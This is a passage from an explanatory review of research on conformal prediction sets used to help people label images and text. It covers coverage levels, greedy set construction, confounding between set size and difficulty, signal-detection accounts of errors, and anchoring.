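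Learning from real answers costs money. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez spent £7,150 on their study, which did not involve trained specialists. Part of that paid for testing every possible set, which a designer who only wanted a good coverage level could skip. The logit model is still useful when unaided answers already exist and new ones are expensive, but the level it produces is better treated as a starting point.

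The same approach can work for actions as well as labels. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people to play a game about containing a wildfire. An AI agent scored the possible moves, and players could choose only moves that scored close enough to the best one. How close was adjustable, from allowing only the AI's top move to allowing any move. The researchers used data from real play to search for the best setting in between, without modeling how players choose. With this help, players scored about 30% higher than players without it and over 2% higher than the AI agent alone, so neither extreme was best, as with coverage levels.

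### Can other sets do better than the best coverage level?

Even at the best coverage level, experts can be less accurate with conformal sets than with sets built directly to improve their accuracy. A conformal set always contains the labels that the classifier ranks highest, down to some cut-off, so it cannot leave out a high-ranked label that people find confusing while keeping a lower-ranked one.

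De Toni and colleagues show this with an example that has three labels, whose true probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When label 1 is correct, the expert is equally likely to pick any of the three. When label 2 or 3 is correct, the expert picks it 60% of the time and picks label 1 the other 40%.

| Set | Coverage | Expert's accuracy | Can a conformal set have this form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 40% | 40% | Yes |
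| {1, 2} | 75% | 41% | Yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | 100% | 49% | Yes |
| {2, 3} | 60% | 60% | No |

Leaving out label 1 means the expert is wrong in the 40% of cases where it is correct, but the expert would have got only a third of those right with the full set. Without label 1, the expert makes no mistakes when label 2 or 3 is correct. The best set omits the most likely label and has lower coverage than two of the three conformal sets.

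In a variant of this example, the expert is right only 20% of the time when label 1 is correct. Accuracy is then 40% with {1}, 34% with {1, 2} and 44% with all three labels. For a single case, accuracy can fall and then rise as the set grows, so it does not always have a single peak.

A designer could look for the best set by checking every combination of labels. A computer can do this easily for 16 labels, but each extra label roughly doubles the number of combinations. De Toni and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their proof starts from a well-known network problem, which is to find the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. They treat each point as a label, make all the labels equally likely, and assume the expert never confuses two linked labels.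 Finding the best set of labels then solves the network problem. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee even a reasonable approximation in every case, unless P = NP.

Their practical alternative is a greedy algorithm, which builds sets one label at a time:

1. Take the k labels that the classifier ranks highest, starting with k = 1.
2. Starting from an empty set, repeatedly add whichever of those k labels gives the highest estimated accuracy, until all k are in.
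3. Repeat for every k, and keep the best set found at any point.

The estimate combines the classifier's probabilities with the logit model of the expert. The candidates include every possible conformal set, so the algorithm's choice never has lower estimated accuracy than a conformal set. In the experiments, the algorithm did as well as checking every combination.

The gains from greedy sets over conformal sets were clearest on artificial tasks. One task had 50 labels, a classifier that was right half the time and an expert who was right 30% of the time alone. The expert's accuracy rose to 56.9% with the best conformal sets and 66.5% with the greedy sets. On a task with ten labels, the same classifier accuracy and a similar expert, accuracy was 52.5% and 56.7%, respectively.

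De Toni and colleagues traced the improvement to pairs of labels that experts confuse. In one of their ten-label tasks, the greedy sets were larger on average, but they contained both the true label and the wrong label the expert most often confused with it two to three times less often.

Higher coverage did not always mean higher accuracy in a comparison of conformal and greedy prediction sets. On one task with a classifier that was right 30% of the time, the best conformal sets had 63.7% coverage and gave 34.0% accuracy, while the greedy sets had 50.2% coverage and gave 36.4% accuracy. By the product formula, accuracy when the set included the correct answer was about 53% with the conformal sets and 73% with the greedy ones.

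The improvement was much smaller on the noisy photographs, where the expert was simulated from real people's unaided answers. From the least to the most noise, greedy sets improved accuracy over conformal sets with the same scoring rule by 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points. Only the last difference is larger than the typical variation between random splits of the images.

The greedy algorithm also had an advantage it would not have in practice, because it used the exact model that generated the simulated expert's choices. A model of real people would be partly wrong, as the human study showed when the same kind of model chose a coverage level. Greedy sets also lack the conformal coverage guarantee, so a designer would depend more on the model being right.

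*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) keeps a coverage requirement but optimizes the sets and the decision rule together, to minimize expected loss in the worst case that the coverage guarantee allows. This theory applies to a decision maker who follows the optimal rule, whereas the accuracy of a person choosing from a list also depends on which options that person tends to confuse.

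## Do large sets cause errors, or do they mark hard cases?

In the logit model from the previous section, each wrong label added to a set makes the right one harder to pick. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people's accuracy did fall as the sets got larger. But this doesn't establish that larger sets cause errors, because conformal sets are large when the AI model is unsure, and people often find the same cases hard.

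Suppose people ignore the prediction sets. They correctly label 90% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones, and the model gives one label for each sharp photograph and five for each blurred one. Accuracy is then 90% with one-label sets and 60% with five-label sets, even though the sets had no effect on anyone's answers. Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor, here the difficulty of the photograph, affects both set size and accuracy.

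If large sets only mark hard cases, a designer who trims them won't make anyone more accurate. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) selected images so that difficulty and set size varied separately, but still notes that set size can itself serve as a measure of difficulty.

### A trial with equal coverage

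Cresswell and colleagues preregistered their trial, publicly committing to a design and main comparisons before collecting data. They recruited 450 people online and randomly assigned 50 to each of the nine combinations of task and kind of help.

In the first task, participants saw a photograph of a household object, taken from an awkward angle, for 0.22 seconds and chose from 20 labels. In the second, they chose one of ten emotions for a Reddit comment. In the third, they decided what type of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as an athlete, a company or a political party, again from 20 labels. Everyone did 20 practice cases, followed by 100 photographs or 50 texts. They saw the right answer after each response and earned a bonus for accuracy.

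For each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's top-3 list and one saw conformal sets with matching coverage. Both groups with help also saw the coverage figure, but not the model's probabilities or its ranking of the labels. They did not have to follow the lists or sets.

| | Objects | Emotions | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first guess correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
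| Average conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Coverage stated to participants | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Adoption rate, top-3 lists | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Adoption rate, conformal sets | 95% | 92% | 99% |

On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with top-3 lists. The next table gives each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two groups were really equally accurate.

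| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 lists over no help | 0.3 (0.1) | 0.8 (0.00005) | 0.6 (0.003) |
| Conformal sets over no help | 0.8 (0.00005) | 1.0 (0.000000005) | 1.0 (0.00000003) |
| Conformal sets over top-3 lists | 0.5 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.02) | 0.7 (0.0008) |

On the emotion task, a d of 0.4 corresponds to 59.1% accuracy with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only the improvement the researchers expected. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, but the p-values for all three comparisons between conformal sets and top-3 lists would still be below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

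Cresswell and colleagues departed from their preregistration in two ways. They replaced a collection of Twitter posts with the Wikipedia sentences after finding that many of the posts were not in English, and they compared the groups in pairs with t-tests instead of the planned analysis of variance. Neither change looks like an attempt to make a weak result seem stronger, and the advantage of conformal sets appeared in three separate groups of people.

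Response times showed no consistent pattern. On the named-entity task, people with conformal sets were faster than both other groups (d = 0.9 and p < 0.0001 for each comparison). No other difference was significant, though people with no help were the fastest on the emotion task.

Coverage was nearly equal, so the higher accuracy with conformal sets can't have come from their containing the right answer more often. The two remaining differences are that conformal sets were shorter on average and that their size showed people how uncertain the model's prediction was. Cresswell and colleagues credit both, but the main comparison can't separate their effects.

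### People with no help struggled with the same cases

The group with no help offers a direct test for confounding. Every case has a conformal set, whether or not a participant sees it, so Cresswell and colleagues could sort the unaided answers by set size. Unaided people were less accurate and slower on cases with larger sets. They never saw the sets, so the sets can't have caused their errors. Among people who did see sets, at least part of the drop in accuracy as sets grew must therefore come from the difficulty of the cases.

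The same sorting allows a fairer comparison, using only the cases where the conformal set had one label. The conformal group saw that label alone, the top-3 group saw it with two others, and the unaided group saw only the full list of options. Random assignment means that the three groups faced equally hard cases. The conformal group was the most accurate on these cases, and its advantage was larger than on cases with bigger sets. The two extra labels, which were nearly always wrong, seem to have lowered the top-3 group's accuracy somewhat.

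This comparison was not preregistered, and Cresswell and colleagues present it in graphs without significance tests. It also does not separate the two explanations, because a participant who sees one label after several longer lists has fewer options to consider but can also infer that the model is confident.

In its analysis of a second set of trials, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) relies on the overlap between the cases that are hard for AI and for people. Its statistical model of people's answers includes the size of each case's conformal set as a proxy for the case's difficulty. In one of the three tasks, naming people's occupations from photographs, the age groups that were harder for the AI to classify were also harder for unaided participants, although the AI's accuracy varied more between groups.

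How closely set size matches disagreement among human annotators depends on the task. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, compared set sizes with the number of different labels annotators gave each image. They used eight models and three ways of building sets on each of four image collections. The table shows the range of rank correlations, where 1 means the two measures put the images in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

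| Images | Annotators per image | Images given more than one label | Correlation with set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10H) | about 50 | 56.2% | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Satellite images | 50 | 97.2% | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| Facial expressions | about 9 | 69.8% | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories | 5 | 15.8% | 0.32 to 0.36 |

Most of these correlations are weak, but they probably understate the overlap. The number of labels that annotators use is a poor measure of how often people go wrong. A satellite image of an airport can properly receive both "airport" and "airplane", so many labels may only mean that the image shows many things. On CIFAR-10H, one of the three methods produced sets that averaged 1.04 labels, so their size hardly varied, which limits how strongly it could correlate with anything. Still, Hagos and Lundström also tried a measure that reflects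 how evenly the annotators split. They could calculate it for two of the collections, and most of those correlations were weak too.

Confounding may therefore be much worse on some tasks than on others. A researcher can measure it by having some people label the same cases without help. Using set size to correct for difficulty is less reliable, because when set size and difficulty are only weakly related, most of the variation in difficulty stays uncorrected.

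### Changing the sets for a fixed pool of cases

A better test is to change the size of the sets while drawing cases from the same pool. If large sets only mark hard cases, overall accuracy should stay the same, because the cases are no harder than before.

In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues kept the model and the target coverage but tuned the conformal method less carefully, which raised the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Fifty new participants were right 56.9% of the time with the larger sets, compared with 59.1% for the original group and 55.4% for people with top-3 lists. At any given set size, the two conformal groups had similar accuracy. The less careful tuning produced fewer single-label sets, on which people were most accurate, and Cresswell and colleagues attribute the drop in overall accuracy to this.

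Similar accuracy at each set size, combined with a lower total, suggests that size itself had an effect, though similar accuracy alone might suggest it had none. Suppose that 40 out of 100 comments have single-label sets and 60 have three-label sets, and that people are right on 32 of the first group (80%) and 30 of the second (50%), for a total of 62. A looser method then gives three labels to ten of the comments that had one. These are likely to be the hardest of the 40, so suppose people had been right on six of them.

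If size has no effect, people are still right on those six comments. Accuracy is then 26 out of 30 (87%) for the remaining singletons and 36 out of 70 (51%) for the three-label sets. Both rates rise because the singletons have lost their hardest comments and the three-label sets have gained some easier ones, but the total stays at 62 correct. If the rates instead stay at 80% and 50%, people are right on 24 and 35 comments, and the total drops to 59. Cresswell and colleagues describe this second pattern, which we would expect if extra labels made people less accurate on the comments that received them.

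However, the evidence for the pattern is thin. Cresswell and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, and they present the pattern as an insight, without significance tests. The two averages have standard errors of 1.2 and 1.3 points, so a gap of 2.2 points or more, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in five. The larger-set group joined after the main trial ended, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two versions. Each group gave only 2,500 answers, spread over several set sizes, which is too few to distinguish a steady rate from one that rose by two or three points.

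In another follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues repeated the object task with new groups for both kinds of set and a weaker image classifier, which was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. People with conformal sets did much better with the stronger model than with the weaker one. People with top-3 lists gained less from the stronger model, although coverage improved by a similar amount for both kinds of set. With the stronger model, many more of the conformal sets had only one label, while the top-3 lists still had three however confident the model was. This follow-up was not preregistered either, but it suggests that a better model helps people more when the list can get shorter as the model becomes more confident.

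The 2025 trials give similar evidence. They tested three ways of building sets on each of three tasks, and the cases in each task fell into two or four demographic groups. For each of the nine combinations of task and method, Cresswell and colleagues compared the group whose cases gained most from the sets with the group whose cases gained least. The difference in benefit tended to be larger when the two groups differed more in average set size or in how often their cases received singletons. It had no clear relation to the difference in coverage.

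Each gain is relative to unaided people on the same group of cases, which controls for how hard the cases are without help but not for the quality of the model's advice. The model is usually most accurate on groups with small sets, so people may gain more there because the suggestions are better rather than because the lists are shorter.

### Showing different sets for the same case

The strongest design shows different people different sets for the same case. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did this in the 2,751-person study, where accuracy fell with set size on the harder images and stayed flat on the easy ones. Every image appeared with 16 different sets, so participants could not judge how hard an image was from the length of its list. That signal complicates the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, but removing it isolates the effect of the options themselves.

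Images of similar difficulty can show different objects, and the mix of objects could change with set size if the classifier ranked some kinds of object higher than others. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* therefore repeats the comparison separately for each true label. For bottles, for example, it divides the photographs into four bands of difficulty and the participants into two halves by their accuracy on bottles. Participants were still more accurate with smaller sets that contained the right label, unless the images were too easy for size to matter. With 1,200 images, 16 labels and four bands, each band has only about 19 images, so the comparison can check the direction of the effect but not measure its exact size.

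Neither paper reports the size of the decline within a band, but Giacchetta and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. They found that people under advisory use were five percentage points less accurate at 98% coverage than at 95%. Only 38.7% of the images had more than one label at 98%, so people's accuracy on those images must have fallen by about 13 points. This is a net figure, because some of the longer sets gained a correct label that the shorter ones had missed, and it is uncertain because the sample was small.

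Part of the decline in accuracy with larger sets remains when difficulty is held fixed, at least on noisy photographs of everyday objects. It occurs only on images that people find hard, and some of it is better described as lost help than as harm, because many of the sets that grew ended up listing every possible answer. Nobody has published figures showing how much of the decline in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues is due to set size and how much is due to difficulty.

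### When the set has one label

Prediction sets with only one label need separate analysis. If experts must choose from the set, they always succeed when that label is correct. The model has in effect answered for them, so their perfect score in these cases doesn't measure how people choose from short lists.

Cases with singletons, or sets that contain only one answer, can account for much of the gain in accuracy. Suppose 200 of 300 cases have singletons. Unaided people would be right on 170 of those 200, and the model is right on 190. On the other 100 cases, people are right on 60 unaided and 70 with the sets. The total rises from 230 correct answers to 260, but 20 of the 30 extra correct answers come from cases in which nobody made a choice. If a study reports only the total, readers could wrongly attribute all 30 to better decisions by people.

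Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez avoid this problem by leaving singletons out when they plot accuracy against set size, so the decline they found begins at two labels and isn't a by-product of the model answering. Their curve of assisted accuracy against the coverage level does include singletons. Most images near its peak have just one label, so much of the peak's height reflects the classifier's accuracy when it is confident.

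When prediction sets are only advisory, people can reject a singleton (a set with one answer), so seeing one doesn't automatically make their decisions more accurate. A singleton works like an ordinary recommendation, except that it appears only when the model is confident. The trial by Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw the model's first guess on every case, so it can't show how much conformal sets add to a single recommendation.

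People using prediction sets may add little to the model's own accuracy on some tasks. When labeling emotions and named entities, people with conformal sets were less accurate than the model alone. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, while the model's first guess was right 67.2% of the time. About 92% of the sets contained the right label, so people picked it at most about 64% of the time when it was there. Even with only two or three suggestions, they often chose a wrong one or a label outside the set.

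On these two tasks, shorter sets may have helped mainly by moving people's answers closer to the model's. If so, the best set size could be one, with no benefit from alternatives. Both models were trained on examples from the same collections and had probably learned the annotators' labelling habits, while participants had only 20 practice cases to learn them from.

In the object task, by contrast, the classifier had no special training for the task, and all three groups of people beat it, including those with no help. Conformal sets raised people's accuracy further, so people and model together did better than either alone. But for labels on which the classifier did badly, such as bandages, batteries and blankets, people with conformal sets tended to be less accurate than people with no help.

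## Why do more options lead to more mistakes?

The usual explanation is that a longer list makes the choice harder, which could happen in at least four ways. People judge each label with some random error, so every extra label gives a wrong one another chance to look best. Some of the added labels may closely resemble the right one. People may not consider every label properly. Finally, a list without ranks or probabilities gives people less information as it grows.

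If close rivals cause most of the errors, designers should focus more on which labels to list than on how many. If missing information is the cause, showing the model's ranking might help more than shortening the list.

### Random error

Signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual decisions, explains the decline without any overload or bias. Suppose a person looking at a photograph gets an impression of how well each label fits and picks the label with the highest impression. The impressions vary at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 0 for a wrong label and on s for the right one, so s measures how well the person can tell them apart. If a list of m labels includes the right one, the chance of a correct answer, in the form given in *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?*,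 is:

P(correct) = ∫ Φ(x)^(m−1) φ(x − s) dx

φ(x − s) is the probability density of the right label giving an impression of x, and Φ(x) is the chance that one wrong label's impression falls below x. All m − 1 wrong labels must fall below x, so Φ(x) is raised to the power m − 1. The integral adds up the product of the two terms over every possible x.

With s = 2.5, accuracy is 96% for two labels, 91% for four, 84% for eight and 75% for 16. The last figure is close to the 76.0% that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez measured when people chose from all 16 labels. Accuracy falls in this calculation even though the person is no more tired or confused with 16 labels than with two, and it would fall even for an ideal decision maker. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* gives a more general formula for the highest accuracy anyone could reach. In one example, that maximum is 74%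 with two alternatives, 64% with three and 58% with four.

How far accuracy falls depends on s. At s = 4, it falls only from 99.8% with two labels to 97.5% with 16, which fits the nearly flat results for easy images. At s = 1, it falls from 76% to 26%.

Researchers developed the theory for stimuli with a measurable strength, such as contrast. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (Bradley and Massof, 2019) extended it to tasks without a physical scale and applied it to face perception in people with impaired vision. A similar approach should work for judging how well the label "bottle" fits a blurred photograph.

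Other models of choice predict different curves. The table compares three models, each tuned to give 75% accuracy with 16 labels. The logit model describes the same process with a different distribution for the random error. The last column shows one of Ding and colleagues' simulated people, who either recognises the right label or guesses.

| Labels on the list | Noisy impressions | Logit model | Recognise or guess |
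|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 91% | 94% | 80% |
| 8 | 84% | 87% | 77% |
| 16 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The logit model predicts slightly more benefit from short lists than the noisy-impressions model, which could partly explain why it overestimates assisted accuracy. The gap between the first and last columns is large enough to measure, but only if the images are equally difficult. If about 73% of the photographs were obvious and the rest unrecognisable, the average would match the last column exactly, even if nobody chose in the way that column assumes.

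If an expert's impression of each label does not depend on which other labels are listed, random error also implies the strict, person-by-person form of monotonicity. An expert who picks the right label from a long list finds it more plausible than every wrong label there, so they would still pick it if some of the wrong labels were removed. Any violations would therefore need another cause.

Extra options may also make people more confident in their wrong answers. Baldassi, Megna and Burr (2006), in *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors*, briefly showed observers up to 16 striped patches, all but one vertical, and asked which way the odd one tilted. With a single patch, observers who got the direction wrong usually saw only a slight tilt and had little confidence. With 16, they saw a strong tilt in the wrong direction and were confident about it. Signal detection theory predicts this,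 because a wrong item must produce a strong impression to stand out among many others.

In a follow-up, Baldassi and colleagues always showed 16 patches but marked either one or all beforehand as possible targets. When they marked only one, the responses looked like those for a single patch, so the effect came from the number of items observers considered, not the number on screen. A prediction set under advisory use works much like those marks.

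The comparison is limited because each patch in that experiment was a separate object with its own random error, whereas a person judges all the labels on a list against the same photograph. A blur that makes "dog" look plausible may do the same for "bear". If wrong labels tend to look more or less plausible together, each extra label adds less risk of a mistake than the formula implies.

### Close rivals

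The examples so far assume that every wrong label is equally plausible. With the right label at s = 2.5 and one ordinary wrong label, accuracy is 96%. Adding an implausible label, with impressions centred on −2, lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Adding a close rival centred on 1.5 instead lowers it to 75%, as large a drop as 14 ordinary wrong labels would cause.

The alternatives also affect difficulty in hearing tests where listeners pick the word they heard from a short list. According to *Interactions between Cognition and Hearing Aid Compression Release Time*, Clopper, Pisoni and Tierney argued that such a test is more demanding when the listed words sound alike, because listeners have to pick up subtle differences between them. A short list of similar words might therefore be harder than a longer list of distinct ones.

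Whether a prediction set includes the labels people confuse depends on how closely the model's mistakes resemble theirs. If the model confuses the same labels as people, the labels that people most often mistake for the correct one are the first to be added as a conformal set grows. When the set includes the correct label, most of the drop in experts' accuracy then occurs as the set grows from one label to two or three. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to people's, those labels can be added at any point, and accuracy falls more gradually. Both cases are plausible, because a classifier trained on photographs labelled by people may learn the similarities they see, but it may also rely on textures or backgrounds that they ignore.

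The public data from the 2,751-person study could help settle this, because researchers also have unaided answers for the same photographs. They could check whether accuracy drops most when the added label is one that unaided people often choose by mistake. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did not break down their results by which labels the sets contained.

Because the sets are nested, their size and content also change together. A drop in accuracy from sets of two labels to sets of three could come from having one more label or from the particular label that was added.

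### When one label changes how the others look

In the calculations above, a new label can attract choices but cannot change how well the other labels seem to fit. Consumer researchers have found that new options can change how people judge the existing ones, which is known as a context effect. For example, adding a clearly worse version of a product can draw buyers towards the better version. Adding a close equivalent tends to take buyers mainly from the product it resembles.

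Something similar could happen with labels. A person torn between "dog" and "cat" might see "wolf" on the list and start looking for features that dogs and wolves share. This would help if the animal is a dog but hurt if it is a cat. Hullman and colleagues describe a related strategy, based on how some participants in an image-labelling experiment seemed to reason, in which people treat labels similar to the listed ones as more likely, even if those labels are not on the list. Under strict use, people cannot choose an unlisted label, but under advisory use this strategy could lead them to the right label when the set narrowly omits it.

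Context effects can therefore make an extra wrong label useful. In the blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Jessica Hullman (2024) suggests that extra alternatives might distract a doctor with conditions that don't apply, or bring up a relevant condition that a hurried doctor had overlooked. Only the first possibility fits the assumption that removing wrong labels never hurts. A useful reminder is most likely when people have to recall the possible answers themselves, and less likely when the task shows all 16 or 20 answers on every screen.

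### Limited attention

Even people who consider every label carefully make random errors, and many people won't be that careful. In rational inattention models from economics, people weigh the effort of thinking against the benefit of a better answer. Hullman and colleagues point out that with about 1,000 possible labels, checking all of them may take more effort than it is worth, so a sensible person checks only a few. On this view, a prediction set reduces the effort of searching, but each label added to it makes that reduction smaller.

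A person can save effort by stopping at the first label that seems good enough. Suppose the right label passes this test 95% of the time and each wrong label passes 5% of the time. The person picks the right label in 95% of cases if it comes first on the list, but in only 44% if it comes last of 16, because one of the 15 earlier labels will often have passed. With a random order, the averages are about 93% for two labels and 66% for 16, leaving aside cases in which nothing passes. Random error produces a similar overall decline but no effect of position, because someone who compares all the labels before choosing would do equally well wherever the right one appears.

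Memory can add to the problem. In the object task run by Cresswell and colleagues, the photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds, so participants had to compare the labels with what they remembered. That memory has more time to fade while they read a longer list. If this matters, longer lists should reduce accuracy more when the picture disappears than when it stays on screen. Researchers who study how people notice changes between two displays have not agreed on where such limits arise. *A major role for retrieval and/or comparison in the set-size effects* reviews theories that locate them in perception, memory or judgement, including some that assume perception of simple features has no limit.

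Response times are weaker evidence about the cause of these mistakes than they may seem. *Neuronal Correlates of the Set-Size Effect in Monkey Lateral Intraparietal Area* reports that in visual search, extra distractors lengthen the time needed to find a target without making it harder to discriminate, so people can take longer without becoming less accurate. They can also stop early, which keeps times short but lowers accuracy. A slow answer could mean that someone read a long list or that two labels seemed equally good, and the total response time doesn't show which. Response times in Cresswell and colleagues' trial showed no consistent pattern, but this neither supports nor rules out limited attention as an explanation. Tracking people's eyes or randomly assigning time limits would be more informative.

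Vision researchers also separate limited attention from random error by measuring how much stronger a target must be to keep accuracy constant as they add distractors. *Set-size effects for sampled shapes* gives the predictions as slopes. On the usual logarithmic scales, these mean that the target must be 15% to 27% stronger each time the number of items doubles if random error is the only problem, and twice as strong if the items compete for a fixed amount of attention. The exact figures depend on the task. In the tilt experiment, the required tilt grew with the square root of the number of patches, or about 41% per doubling, and a model with only random error reproduced this increase.

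A similar test for prediction sets would vary both the length of the list and the noise in the photograph. The photographs already exist at other noise levels, so researchers would only need to collect new answers.

### Choice overload

Writers on prediction sets sometimes cite research on choice overload, the idea that too many options leave people worse off. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez give it as a reason to expect monotonicity and cite, among other work, a 2015 meta-analysis by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman.

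The evidence applies only loosely to prediction sets. Most of the experiments are about shopping, and they measure whether people buy something, how satisfied they are or whether they regret the choice. There is no correct answer when someone chooses a favourite jam, so these outcomes don't show whether people can find the true label on a list.

Researchers also disagree about the average effect of choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined many experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. Chernev and colleagues argued that overload appears under particular conditions, such as when the options are complex or people are unsure what they want. Neither result gives a number of labels at which accuracy should start to fall. Signal detection theory is a better basis for expecting a decline because it deals directly with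 right and wrong answers.

### What an unranked set leaves out

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a set without the model's ranking or probabilities. In the example from the first section, the model assigned probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.05 to the four labels in a set. If these probabilities are correct, always picking the first label is right 62% of the time. A person who sees the four labels in no particular order, and can't judge the case independently, can only guess and is right about 24% of the time. The set has 97% coverage, but it leaves out the model's ranking, which is the most useful part of the prediction.

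Hullman and colleagues examine how a person can rationally use a prediction set. When a model gives calibrated probabilities, which match how often each label is correct, and the person knows nothing that the model does not, the best decision follows directly from those probabilities. A prediction set does not show which of its labels is more likely to be correct, so its best use depends on what else the person knows.

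The argument begins with two ideal decision makers. The first knows exactly how a case's features relate to its true label and gains nothing from the prediction set, because the features already contain everything relevant. The second cannot use the features but knows how often each label was correct whenever a given set appeared. This person's rule is to choose the label that was most often correct with that set. It relies on past frequencies rather than the coverage guarantee, and learning those frequencies takes a lot of data when there are many possible sets.

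Real people are probably somewhere in between, and Hullman and colleagues describe several simpler strategies they might use. In one, the person starts with a view of how common each label is. Suppose they give A, B and C chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a system with 95% coverage returns B and C. They divide the 95% between B and C in the original two-to-one ratio, so B gets 63%, C gets 32%, and A gets the remaining 5%. This method treats average coverage as if it applied to this set and assumes that the set reveals nothing about B relative to C. In another strategy, the person treats all the listed labels as equally likely.

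A cautious person might instead choose whatever has the least bad worst outcome among the listed possibilities. Other researchers have proved this rule optimal for one kind of risk-averse goal. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* extends the approach to expected loss by adding a penalty for outcomes outside the set. If the worst loss from an action is a within the set and a larger amount b outside it, the worst expected loss is:

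a + α(b − a)

This rule can guide a doctor choosing between treatments with different risks, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to name the right label choose among several. Suppose every error counts as a loss of 1 and every correct answer as 0. If the set has one label, choosing it has a worst expected loss of α. If the set has two or more, any label the person picks could be wrong while another listed label is right, so every choice has a worst expected loss of 1 and the rule gives no reason to prefer one. The rule also depends on coverage holding for each individual case, which conformal prediction can't guarantee.

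Hullman and colleagues conclude that no single procedure is best for someone who has only a prediction set and wants the best average result. They do not see this as a reason to abandon prediction sets, since people often fail to use probabilities ideally either.

Lost information matters most when the model's predictions reflect information that people lack, and least when people can judge the case well themselves. In the emotion task, for example, the model alone was more accurate than people using its sets. Showing the ranking in that task might have helped, although participants could then have simply copied the top label.

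There is little evidence on how much a ranking or probabilities would help. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison of conformal sets with top-k lists that showed the model's probabilities. The sets had their biggest advantage on unfamiliar kinds of images, where accuracy was only 4 percentage points higher than with the lists. The two displays also differed in length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the probabilities. But it suggests that showing probabilities is not enough to make a fixed-length list better than a conformal set.

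### How could an experiment tell these explanations apart?

All four explanations predict that longer lists reduce accuracy on hard images and change it little on easy ones, so the main result of the 2,751-person study can't show which ones are right. Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing people's accuracy with the accuracy that specific strategies would produce, rather than only searching for the best coverage level. The table shows which results would distinguish the explanations.

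| Explanation | Distinguishing result | Evidence with prediction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | For a single image, accuracy follows the signal-detection curve, wherever the right label is on the list | Published curves combine many images |
| Close rivals | Lists of equal length give different accuracy, depending on which wrong labels they contain | Only simulations have varied the labels this way |
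| Limited attention | People miss the right label more often when it comes late in the list or time is short | Total response times, which are ambiguous |
| Lost information | Adding ranks or probabilities to the same sets raises accuracy | One comparison, which also changed the length of the lists |

Random error almost certainly plays some part, because people sometimes give different answers to the same hard image, but its share is unknown. A single experiment could estimate the shares of all four causes by showing people the same photographs with lists of two, four or eight labels. It would also randomly vary whether the wrong labels are often confused with the right one, the order of the list, and whether the list shows the model's probabilities. It would need many answers per photograph, because averaging over easy and hard images can hide how accuracy changes with the length of the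 list.

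## Do people pick wrong labels because the set contains them?

A wrong label in the set can do harm by competing with the right one, as the previous section described. It might also do harm through anchoring, where people give too much weight to a label's presence in the set and neglect the labels outside it.

Anchoring matters mainly under advisory use, because answers under strict use can't show whether people would have looked beyond the set. It is most dangerous when the set omits the true label, because people who look only at the set will never consider that label.

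### When is it reasonable to follow the list?

A label is more likely to be correct if the set contains it. Suppose someone is right in 76% of cases without help, and forms an opinion before checking a set with 95% coverage. Assume that their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and that the set omits 80% of their wrong answers. Out of 1,000 cases, the set then omits 38 of their 760 right answers and 192 of their 240 wrong ones. So when the set omits their answer, that answer is right in only 38 of 230 cases, or 17%.

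The set contains the true label in 182 of those 230 cases. Switching to a listed label improves accuracy if the person picks the right one in more than 38 of the 182, or about 21%. The argument for switching is stronger if the set tends to omit the true label in cases that the person also gets wrong.

Someone who always switches still loses the 38 answers that were right. An experiment limited to those 38 cases would make a sensible policy look like a bias. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) makes a similar objection to a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using an AI model that the researchers described as 85% accurate but that was right only about 60% of the time. Workers who saw the model's predictions did better than unaided workers when those predictions were right and worse when they were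 wrong. Collins argues that this isn't bias, because the workers could have avoided the losses only by ignoring a source they had reason to trust.

Influence is different from over-reliance. A list influences people if seeing it changes how often they choose the wrong labels on it. Testing for this requires a comparison with people who label the same cases without the list. People over-rely on the list if they follow it more than its accuracy justifies, so testing for over-reliance also requires knowing how often following the list leads to the correct label.

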